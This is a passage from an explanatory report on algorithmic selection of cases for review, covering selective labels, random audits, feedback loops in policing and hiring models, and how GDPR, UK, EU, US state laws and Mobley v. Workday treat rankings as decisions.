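When an algorithm selects claims for review using a fixed cut-off on its score, unrecorded information matters less, because the algorithm uses only recorded data. But claims below the cut-off are never reviewed, so any estimate for them must extrapolate from higher-scoring claims. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that unrecorded information plays no role and that comparable cases exist. If the decision-maker sees unrecorded information, the paper can give only partial answers.

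Expert judgement can also substitute for the missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines recorded outcomes with decisions on which experts consistently agree. In its simulations, outcomes existed only for cases that a person had chosen to investigate, as at a child-maltreatment hotline. The method did best in every scenario except the one where it was known to fail. However, experts can agree on a mistake, and there is no expert decision to use for a claim that nobody has opened.

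### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Researchers can learn more by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix. One judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and another releases 90. A researcher can have an algorithm choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear. Comparing that number with the same count for the strict judge's 70 shows whether the algorithm or the strict judge chose better. The court has every outcome on file because all these defendants were released. The method still can't show whether the 10 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have appeared if released.

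In a 2025 paper that D'Amour explains, Ben-Michael and colleagues work out how much a lender or court can learn from a randomised trial. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to officers who see an AI system's advice and 1,000 to officers who don't. The officers without advice approve 700 applicants, of whom 630 repay and 70 default. Those with advice approve 720, of whom 655 repay and 65 default. Chance aside, both groups of applicants contain the same number of people who would repay, so the officers with advice must have wrongly refused 25 fewer of them. The lender can work this out without knowing how many either group of officers wrongly refused.

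The trial can't show as precisely how the AI system would do alone. Suppose that officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applications and that the system would approve 60 of those. On those 60, the system could make anywhere from 60 more mistakes than the officers, if everyone would default, to 60 fewer, if everyone would repay. The difference between their total mistakes could therefore fall anywhere within a range of 120 per 1,000 applications. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how data from both halves of a trial can narrow this range further than data from the more lenient half alone.

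An algorithm with one cut-off for everyone removes the differences that these methods rely on. An agency could restore some of those differences by randomly assigning its offices slightly different cut-offs. It would then learn about claims just below the usual cut-off, but not about those with the lowest scores.

### Checking some claims at random

The most direct way to learn about the unreviewed claims is to draw some at random and review them. If staff check $n$ claims and a share $p$ contains an error, the true share probably lies within

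$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A range calculated this way contains the true share about 95% of the time. In the invented agency, 4.2% of the unreviewed claims contain an error, so a typical sample of 200 will include about eight claims with errors. The table assumes that the sample's error rate matches the true rate.

| | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range for the error rate | 1.4% to 6.9% | 2.9% to 5.4% |
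| Errors among the 9,600 claims | 130 to 670 | 280 to 520 |
| Algorithm's recall | 13% to 43% | 16% to 26% |
| Sound claims that staff review | 192 | 958 |
| Share of existing review capacity | 50% | 250% |

Halving the range takes about four times as many checks. The formula is also rough when the sample contains only eight errors. A more accurate one gives a range of 2.2% to 7.9% for 200 checks. Even the wide range is useful, because the agency can be fairly confident that the algorithm missed more errors than the 100 it selected.

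Random checks take staff time away from the claims the algorithm flags. If 200 random checks replace half of the algorithm's 400 claims, staff will find about 50 fewer errors on its list, at the average precision of 25%, but will find about eight in the random sample. The loss is probably smaller than this, because the agency would drop the claims with the lowest scores. A sample of 1,000 would take two and a half times the staff's entire capacity.

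The checks also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Staff would review 23 correct claims for each error in the random sample, compared with three for each error on the algorithm's list.

Reviewers also miss errors. The invented agency's staff found 90 of the 100 errors in the claims they reviewed. If they found the same share in a random sample of claims, they would estimate the error rate at about 3.8% instead of 4.2%.

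Rare problems are much harder to measure. If one unreviewed claim in 1,000 involves serious fraud, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including none. Finding none would still be compatible with a fraud rate of up to about 1.5%, or more than 140 claims.

### When a model learns from its own selections

An agency that checks only the cases its algorithm selects may also use the results to train the next version. In another invented example, an agency divides 1,000 reviews a year between two districts in proportion to the errors staff found in each the year before. District A has errors in 10% of its claims, and district B in 11%.

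In the first year, each district gets 500 reviews, and staff find 50 errors in A and 55 in B. B therefore gets 524 of the 1,000 reviews in the second year, which is in proportion to the true error rates. But B now has more reviews as well as more errors per review, so its share of reviews keeps growing. It reaches 72% in the eleventh year and 87% in the twenty-first, although neither district's error rate has changed.

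Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove a similar result for police patrols. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, and is more likely to visit the one with more crimes recorded so far. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. If the areas have equal crime rates, patrols can settle into almost any split between them, depending on the initial records and luck.

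They built on a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac, who tested PredPol, a commercial system for predicting where crime will occur, on data from Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate where people probably used drugs. In the simulation, when police added the crimes they discovered to the data, the software kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated true rates.

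Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose towards 100%. Because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is there, including their reports weakened the feedback loop, but did not remove it.

Random patrols would have revealed the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the incidents they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct division. The correction relies on police discovering crimes at the same rate as they occur, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work with the skewed data that real police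 forces have.

The benefits agency could avoid this loop by using the number of errors per review instead of the total, but its model could still keep a wrong estimate. Suppose 10% of claims of some unusual kind contain an error. There is about a 12% chance that the first 20 reviews of such claims find none. If that happens, the model may score these claims so low that nobody reviews another, and the mistake persists. If the estimate were too high, staff would keep reviewing these claims and soon discover the mistake.

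### A bonus for uncertainty in hiring

Hiring algorithms can get stuck in the same way on applicants unlike those the employer has interviewed. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a remedy using records of 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

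The researchers built two models. The first, an ordinary supervised learning model, ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated chance of being hired} + \alpha B$$

Here $B$ increases as an applicant's characteristics differ more from those in the training data, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight $B$ gets. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 12% and a bonus of 2 points, while another has 9% and a bonus of 8 points. The second applicant ranks higher, with 17 points to 14. As the company interviews more people like her, the bonus shrinks and the estimate matters more.

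Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then compared the applicants the models would have selected over the next 16 months with those the recruiters did select, keeping the number of interviews the same.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
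| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model cut their share of interviews by more than half, and the model with the bonus more than doubled it. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the model with the bonus still gave 14% of interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants, with a small loss of quality.

Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the ordinary model's selections match the make-up of the applicant pool. The model's estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to timing, because the quota required roughly the same number of Black or Hispanic applicants from every hundred, however strong that hundred was.

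The company had recorded every applicant's characteristics, so the figures on who would get an interview are fairly reliable. The hiring rates for the models are less certain because the models chose many people whom the company never interviewed (the selective labels problem). Li and colleagues estimated how often these people would have been hired from the results of interviewed applicants with similar characteristics.

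This would mislead if recruiters could spot strengths or weaknesses that were missing from the data. But recruiters never met the applicants, and the company assigned applications to them at random. If recruiters had this ability, those who let fewer people through should have chosen better candidates, but they did not.

Other comparisons relied on actual interview results. Li and colleagues estimated recruiters' preferences and compared them with the model's scores for people the company had interviewed. Of the applicants whom only the model with the bonus placed in the top half, 16.6% got the job, compared with 6.3% of those whom only recruiters' preferences placed there. The difference was smaller in a test on applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter had their file. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from this model and 6.3% of those with low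 scores, a difference that could be due to chance.

"Quality" here means that the applicant received and accepted an offer, so any prejudice among interviewers would affect the measure. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. They saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months, so the greater diversity came from the bonus itself rather than from what the extra interviews revealed. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicant quality over time, algorithms with such a bonus learned about the changes more effectively.

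### Random slots and human nominations

An organisation without such a model can reserve some places on the list for cases drawn at random. If the invented agency gave 20 of its 400 places to claims from below the cut-off, staff would expect to find less than one error among them. At 20 checks per round, it would take ten rounds to collect 200, and the pattern of errors might have changed by then.

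A large organisation can learn much faster, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the pool. A department that carries out a million reviews a year, as DWP does in Universal Credit, could use 1% of them for random checks. With an error rate near 4%, the estimate would be accurate to about 0.4 percentage points.

In hiring, a shortlist place filled at random may go to someone with little chance of getting the job instead of a stronger candidate. A bonus for applicants whose scores are uncertain uses the place better, because it favours the people the employer has most to learn about. But a lottery is easier to explain, and it gives even applicants with ordinary records and low scores a chance.

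Staff could also nominate cases that the algorithm left out. Senegal's experiment suggests this can be valuable, since tax inspectors found more evasion in the cases they chose themselves than in those the algorithm chose. But nominations can bring back favouritism and prejudice, and they can't show how many errors remain in the pool, because staff nominate the cases they find suspicious. Looking beyond the list also takes staff time, which the algorithm was meant to save.

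The agency can guard against favouritism by requiring a short reason for each nomination and hiding the source of each case from the reviewer. It can then compare the results for nominated cases with those for the lowest-ranked cases on the algorithm's list. If nominated claims contain errors twice as often, replacing some of the algorithm's choices with nominations will find more errors, even if nobody can say what the staff noticed.

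### Is it fair to investigate people at random?

A periodic audit draws a larger random sample, perhaps once a year, and gives a better estimate for that period than filling a few places on each list at random. It also means investigating people nobody has reason to suspect. They may have to find years of old documents, and knowing that the agency needed a statistic does little to ease that burden.

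Selecting people by risk doesn't avoid this problem, since 300 of the 400 people on the invented agency's list had also done nothing wrong. A random draw at least gives everyone the same chance, and being selected doesn't suggest guilt. The audit also helps protect people from an algorithm that wrongly targets their group, because it shows whether that group really makes more errors.

Giving everyone an equal chance of being checked doesn't justify every kind of check. A reasonable audit would start with records the agency already holds, keep paying people during the check, and exempt anyone reviewed recently. A home search would need much stronger grounds than the wish to test a model. Gentler checks may miss some errors, so the agency should treat the number it finds as a minimum. Some decisions are too serious to make at random. A court can't randomly release dangerous defendants to find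 out who would reoffend, so researchers have to rely on differences between judges.

### Letting omitted people ask for a review

People an algorithm leaves out could instead ask a person to look at their case. This suits rejected job applicants and people whose benefits are too low, but it won't help an agency find overpayments, because few people ask anyone to check whether they owe money.

A request for review can supply information the data lack, such as the reason for a long gap in a CV. This is particularly valuable to applicants who keep being rejected for different jobs by the same vendor's tool. But people can ask only if they know the algorithm left them out, and those who do ask will tend to be confident and well informed. Their cases are not a random sample, so the share of successful requests is a poor guide to how many mistakes the algorithm makes.

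Employers may also worry about getting too many requests for review. At pymetrics, the average position attracted about 2,400 applications, and the models did not recommend roughly 1,000 of them. If one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, a recruiter would have 100 more files to read, which would take a little over eight hours at five minutes each. An employer that doesn't have that much time could pick some of the requests at random, provided it told applicants it was doing so.

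## When do laws and public registers count the selection as part of the decision?

A rejected applicant's legal right to have a person look at her file usually depends on whether the algorithm made the decision or influenced it enough. Laws differ on how large the algorithm's role must be.

Three cases help compare the rules. A benefits agency's model flags a claim for possible fraud, and a caseworker then reviews it properly. An employer's software ranks a job applicant 800th out of 1,000, and the recruiter opens only the top 40 files. A hospital's software moves a patient down a triage queue, so she sees the same doctor, but later.

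### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. If the rule is read narrowly, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve every score-based recommendation.

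The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

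Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court found that the score itself could meet all these conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

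The court treated the score as the decision, so Article 22 would still apply to it if a bank employee merely signed the refusal. Human judgement at the bank changes this only if it makes the bank rely less on the score.

The court counted the score as a decision mainly to avoid a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank could not, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Treating the score as a preparatory step would let the two companies avoid a duty that either would have if it did everything itself.

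The judgment doesn't ban scoring. An organisation can still make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, the law may authorise them for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. So even if a fraud flag counted as a decision, a government could make it lawful, though people would still need protections such as a way to challenge the result.

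### How far the judgment reaches

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. If another bank weighed the same score against payslips and often lent to people with low scores, the score might not be a decision there. A vendor therefore can't tell whether Article 22 applies without knowing what its customers do with its software's output.

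The finding also covered only low scores. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 300 of them score below its usual minimum. The bank refuses 290 of those 300, along with 210 of the 700 who score higher. It therefore refuses 97% of the low scorers, so for them the score is close to final. Anyone who applies the SCHUFA test to an average over all applicants could miss this, because the score and the bank's decision agree in only 780 of the 1,000 cases, which suggests that the bank uses its own judgment.

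For a fraud flag, the answer depends on which step counts as the decision. A caseworker who reviews every flagged claim, and finds most of them correct, does not draw strongly on the flag when deciding who owes money, but the agency may still draw strongly on it when deciding whom to investigate. The argument that it does is much stronger for Rotterdam, which largely followed its model's ranking, than for Copenhagen, which follows up only a small share of flags. A court would also have to accept that the investigation itself affects people seriously enough, which should be easier to show for a home search than for a request for one document.

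Shortlists from an outside vendor are the closest match to SCHUFA, because the vendor knows how the score works and the employer, who rejects the applicant, may not. If the employer runs its own software, the same organisation has the information and makes the decision, so the gap in protection largely disappears. But an applicant ranked 800th then has a simpler argument, because nobody opened her file and her rejection already looks like a decision based solely on automated processing. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of such a decision.

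The recruiter can't have compared the applicant ranked 800th with anyone, because she knew nothing about that applicant. An employer could argue that by choosing five people to interview, she also decided against the other 995. That would be convincing if she had looked at all 1,000 files. Binns and Veale's observation that a process with human input can be fully automated for some of the people in it supports the applicant. SCHUFA did not settle this question, because the lender in that case had received a score for the person it refused.

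### The UK's test of human involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

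Under the old rule, an organisation needed one of a few exceptions before it could make a significant decision without human involvement. It can now generally do so if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, are still subject to a stricter rule and require explicit consent or a legal basis that includes substantial public interest.

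The Act defines a significant decision "in relation to a data subject", meaning a particular person. This makes it harder for an employer to answer a complaint from the applicant ranked 800th by pointing to the recruiter's careful reading of the top 40 files, because there may have been no human involvement in her case.

LOTI, London's innovation office for local government, worked with the law firm Shoosmiths on guidance for the city's councils about human review. *Humans in the lead* (2026) recommends review that is timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. This is sound advice for flagged cases, but it doesn't help with cases that never reach a reviewer.

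Ministers can use regulations to specify which situations count as meaningful human involvement and which do not, so they could settle how the law treats unopened applications without waiting for a court to rule.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The recruiter had an opportunity to open the 800th file, so the rejection would not count as entirely automated under this test. In effect, the test exempts soft selection, even if the decision-maker never looks beyond the top of the list.

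### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their purpose, so nobody has to work out first who made a particular decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reclaim them, and systems for emergency patient triage. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses, such as risk management and human oversight, until December 2027.

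The Act does not treat a listed system as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing only "a preparatory task to an assessment". Not every shortlisting tool qualifies, even though shortlisting prepares for the recruiter's assessment. The preamble's examples are tasks such as indexing, searching and translating documents, and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that uses personal data to predict how well applicants would do a job is profiling them, so it remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

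The list leaves out some tools that affect who gets an interview. The European company whose hiring platform sorted profiles by last name would probably not need to comply for that feature, because alphabetical sorting is not AI and does not assess anyone.

A model that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is probably on the list, because the agency examines those claims to find out whether it should reduce or reclaim a payment. The case is less clear-cut than that of a hiring score, since the agency could argue that its model only chooses which claims to examine and does not assess eligibility.

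### New York City and California

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, counts screening candidates as an employment decision in itself. It covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can easily claim that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the software's score. If a recruiter opens only the top 40 files, this may be true of those 40 applicants, but the ranking was the only factor for the applicant ranked 800th.

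Employers who use such a tool must tell candidates that they use it and publish the results of an independent bias audit. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or gives them high scores, so it measures the selection stage directly. It does not have to cover age or disability.

California has two sets of rules that differ greatly in scope. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who glances at a score and clicks "reject" doesn't meet this standard. Neither does a recruiter who never opens the file of an applicant ranked 800th, so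 the regulations should cover that applicant too.

California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, go much further. They apply to a computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making". They would cover a ranking even if the recruiter opened all 1,000 files.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, after a postponement, a federal lawsuit and much criticism from industry (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

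The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. Of these laws, this one describes the selection stage most directly. A shortlist constrains a decision even if the recruiter chooses freely from it.

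CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Colorado to tighten its "materially influence" threshold, pointing to California's narrower test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. But Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* considers "materially influence" a higher bar than the 2024 law's "substantial factor", which covered a system that merely assisted with a decision and could alter it.

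Because it is hard to prove that a score changed an outcome, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposes to presume that an algorithm's output materially influenced a decision if the output ranks people, "constrains an option set" or meets another listed criterion. The presumption would apply only if the output also concerned the person affected and matched the outcome, and if the decision-maker reviewed it or the business used it to screen what she saw.

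The department put forward two versions of the test, with different ways to rebut the presumption. Under one, a business could point to evidence that the decision-maker never viewed the output. The employer could then argue that the score of the applicant ranked 800th didn't influence the recruiter because she never saw it, even though the low score is why she never saw the file. Under the other, the business would need evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, which the recruiter didn't do for this applicant.

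SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, preferred the version based on independent review, with changes. Firms can satisfy that version more easily for applicants whose files someone reads, but it would also better protect applicants whose files no one reads. SIFMA also asked the department to accept that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. This is reasonable for cases that someone then reviews thoroughly, but it doesn't account for the cases that the sorting leaves unreviewed.

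An October revision of Colorado's draft AI rules kept a presumption that an AI tool influenced the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives one of the draft's examples, in which the presumption applies even though a manager interviews every employee the tool scored for promotion and reads their files. An employer that hires from a staffing firm's AI-generated shortlist remains responsible for complying with the law.

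Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the public hearing disagreed particularly about cases in which the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. A presumption deals with these cases by making the business produce the evidence. That seems fair, since an applicant can't see how the recruiter used the score, but the presumption will also cover some businesses whose staff ignored the score.

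Colorado adopted final rules in late November 2026, but they may not take effect on schedule because the AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

Under the law, a rejected applicant must receive a description of the technology's role within 30 days. She can also ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 960 unopened files may well argue that reviewing them all would not meet that standard.

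In the fraud and hospital cases, exclusions in Colorado's law settle whether it applies, so no one needs to measure the algorithm's influence on the decision. The law excludes technology used for fraud prevention. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) adds that organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt, and that the department considers state and local governments to be outside the law.

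### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He claims that its recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He and four others over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025.

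US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer in these cases. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin still let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' "agent". Under that theory, a vendor can be liable for discrimination if employers use its software to decide whom to reject and whom to move forward, a task traditionally done by their own staff. The theory treats screening as part of hiring, even if the vendor never makes a job offer.

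In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can join. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) describes the proposed group as people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday denied that its software recommends anyone and argued that the tools' effect could vary by employer.

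Lin found that the applicants had enough in common because Workday's system was allegedly used to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she considered the central issue to be whether the system disadvantaged people over 40. In her view, common evidence could show this regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes her as saying that the applicants were allegedly "required to compete on unequal footing".

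In SCHUFA, the score counted as a decision because the lender relied heavily on it. Here, the alleged harm is the unequal competition itself, so an older applicant ranked 800th could belong to the group without showing that she would have got the job under a fair ranking. Reliance on the ranking may still matter later, for example when a court works out what each person lost.

The group could be very large. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. That figure is for applications rather than people, and it doesn't show how many of the rejections followed an AI recommendation.

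Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over *disparate impact*, which is when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country agree, but Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, warns against reading too much into that order, which dealt with whether the claims were legally possible, not whether they were true.

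In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law continue. In her latest ruling, in July, she refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on disparate impact. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the two sides were still gathering evidence. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and Workday can still try to show that the applicants' situations are too different to be decided in one case.

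### Public registers

The UK and US governments publish registers of algorithms that public bodies use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments and many related public bodies to publish a record of any tool that has "a significant influence" on a decision-making process that affects the public, or that interacts directly with the public.

This register includes DWP's records of its urgent-message tool and its advances model. Claimants don't deal directly with either tool, so DWP presumably published the records because of the tools' influence. DWP can list the advances model as influential and still maintain that the model makes no automated decisions, because the standard covers influence on a process, while data-protection law depends on human involvement in a decision.

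US federal agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses under a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The inventory includes uses whether or not they influence decisions about people, with exceptions such as national security. A use counts as "high-impact", and needs extra safeguards, if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If a federal employee reviews a flagged claim thoroughly, the agency can argue that the evidence from the review, rather than the flag, was the principal basis for stopping the payment.

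The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. So a US agency that used a formula with weights set by people, like the one in Senegal's tax experiment, might not have to list it, however many audits the formula selected.

### The three cases compared

The table shows whether each rule would probably cover the algorithm's part in each case, if the case arose where the rule applies.

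| Rule | Fraud flag, then a full review | Applicant ranked 800th, file never opened | Patient moved down a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Not for the payment decision; possibly for an intrusive investigation | Probably yes | Possibly, if staff follow the order and the delay is serious |
| UK human involvement test | No, if the review is meaningful | Probably yes | Possibly, if nobody checks the order and the delay is serious |
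| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably yes | Yes, if AI scored her | Yes for emergency triage; otherwise it depends on the system |
| New York City hiring law | No | Yes | No |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | No | Probably yes | Probably not |
| California employment rules | No | Yes | No |
| Colorado law, from January 2027 | No, because of exclusions | Probably yes | Usually no, because of exclusions |
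| Theory in *Mobley* | No | Yes, if the ranking disadvantages a protected group; no final ruling yet | No |
| UK transparency standard | Yes | Yes, if a covered public body is hiring | Yes, if a covered public body runs the queue |
| US federal inventory | Yes, if a federal agency uses AI | Yes, if a federal agency uses AI | Yes, if a federal hospital uses AI |

The applicant ranked 800th is the easiest case for most of the employment and data-protection rules. The ranking led to her rejection and nobody considered her individually, so she is covered whether a rule depends on the algorithm's influence or on the absence of a human. She would have more trouble finding out about the ranking. Under the GDPR, an employer must tell applicants about automated decisions, but an employer that believes its recruiter made every decision will not think it has any to disclose. The notice Colorado requires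 would help her more, because employers have to send it even when a person made the final choice.

The answers for the fraud flag differ because the rules apply to different steps. Under a test of human involvement in the payment decision, the answer is "no", since the caseworker makes that decision. The UK's transparency standard covers the whole process, including the flag that determines whose claim the caseworker sees. Colorado's legislators excluded fraud prevention, so the flag would be exempt even if the caseworker followed it every time.

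The patient's case is harder because she still gets the treatment, but later. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome covers decisions that deny or restrict access to a service, but it mentions delay only in connection with prices and other terms. To count under the GDPR and the UK Act, the delay would have to affect her about as seriously as a legal decision. An extra month's wait with a growing tumour might meet that test, but an extra ten minutes with a sprained ankle would not. The same software could therefore make a significant decision about one patient but not another, and the hospital may not know which until a doctor has examined them both.

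## How can the algorithm's share of influence be measured?

Several of these laws depend on how much an algorithm influenced a decision, but they don't specify how to measure that influence. The simplest measure is how often people override the algorithm, which an organisation can count from its own files. Other measures compare the outcome with what would have happened under a different selection, or divide credit for the outcome between the algorithm and the people. These measures can produce very different values for the same system.

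### The override rate

At the invented benefits agency, the algorithm flagged 400 of 10,000 claims. Staff corrected 90 of these and took no action on the other 310. If taking no action on a flag counts as an override, the override rate is 310/400, or 77.5%.

This override rate doesn't prove that staff make up their own minds, because it depends heavily on the algorithm's precision. Only 100 of the 400 flagged claims contained an error, so staff who judged every claim perfectly would still have overridden 75% of the flags. If all 400 had contained an error and staff had again found nine in ten, the rate would have been 10%. Staff would have been just as careful, and in either case the algorithm would have chosen every claim they reviewed. The rate also leaves out the 9,600 claims the algorithm didn't flag, because staff never saw them and so couldn't override its selection.

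A low override rate is hard to interpret too. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendation. They define her *responsiveness* as the probability that she follows the recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. If she would have agreed anyway in a share $a$ of cases, and her responsiveness is $J$, the share of cases in which she and the algorithm agree is

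$$a + (1-a)J$$

Suppose a reviewer would have agreed with an algorithm's recommendation in 80% of cases without seeing it, and follows it in half of the rest. Her decisions will match the recommendation in 90% of cases, although seeing it changed only 10% of her decisions. Measuring the recommendation's influence therefore requires finding out what she would have decided without it.

The override rate is more useful for tracking one office over time. If precision stays at 25% but staff override fewer flags, they may have started to rely on the flag rather than the file.

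### The displacement share

The *displacement share* is the share of final outcomes that would have fallen on someone else if the agency had formed the option set differently. If the agency's staff had picked 400 claims themselves, they would have corrected 70 payments, including 25 of the 90 they actually corrected.

| | Corrected with the algorithm's list | Not corrected with the algorithm's list |
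|---|---|---|
| Corrected with staff's own list | 25 | 45 |
| Not corrected with staff's own list | 65 | 9,865 |

Staff corrected 65 of the 90 payments only because of the algorithm's list, so the displacement share is 65/90, or 72%. Another 45 people avoided a correction that staff would have made if they had chosen the claims, though any who were being underpaid lost out. The list therefore changed the result for 110 people, although it raised the total number of corrections by only 20.

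Unlike the override rate, this measure captures the effect of selection, but it depends on what the agency would have done instead. Each claim would have a 4% chance of being on a random list of 400, so the list would probably include only three or four of the 90, and the displacement share would be about 96%. If the agency would otherwise have used last year's version of the algorithm, and 80 of the 90 corrections would still have happened, the share would be 11%. An agency deciding whether to keep its algorithm should compare it with whatever would replace it, which is seldom random selection.

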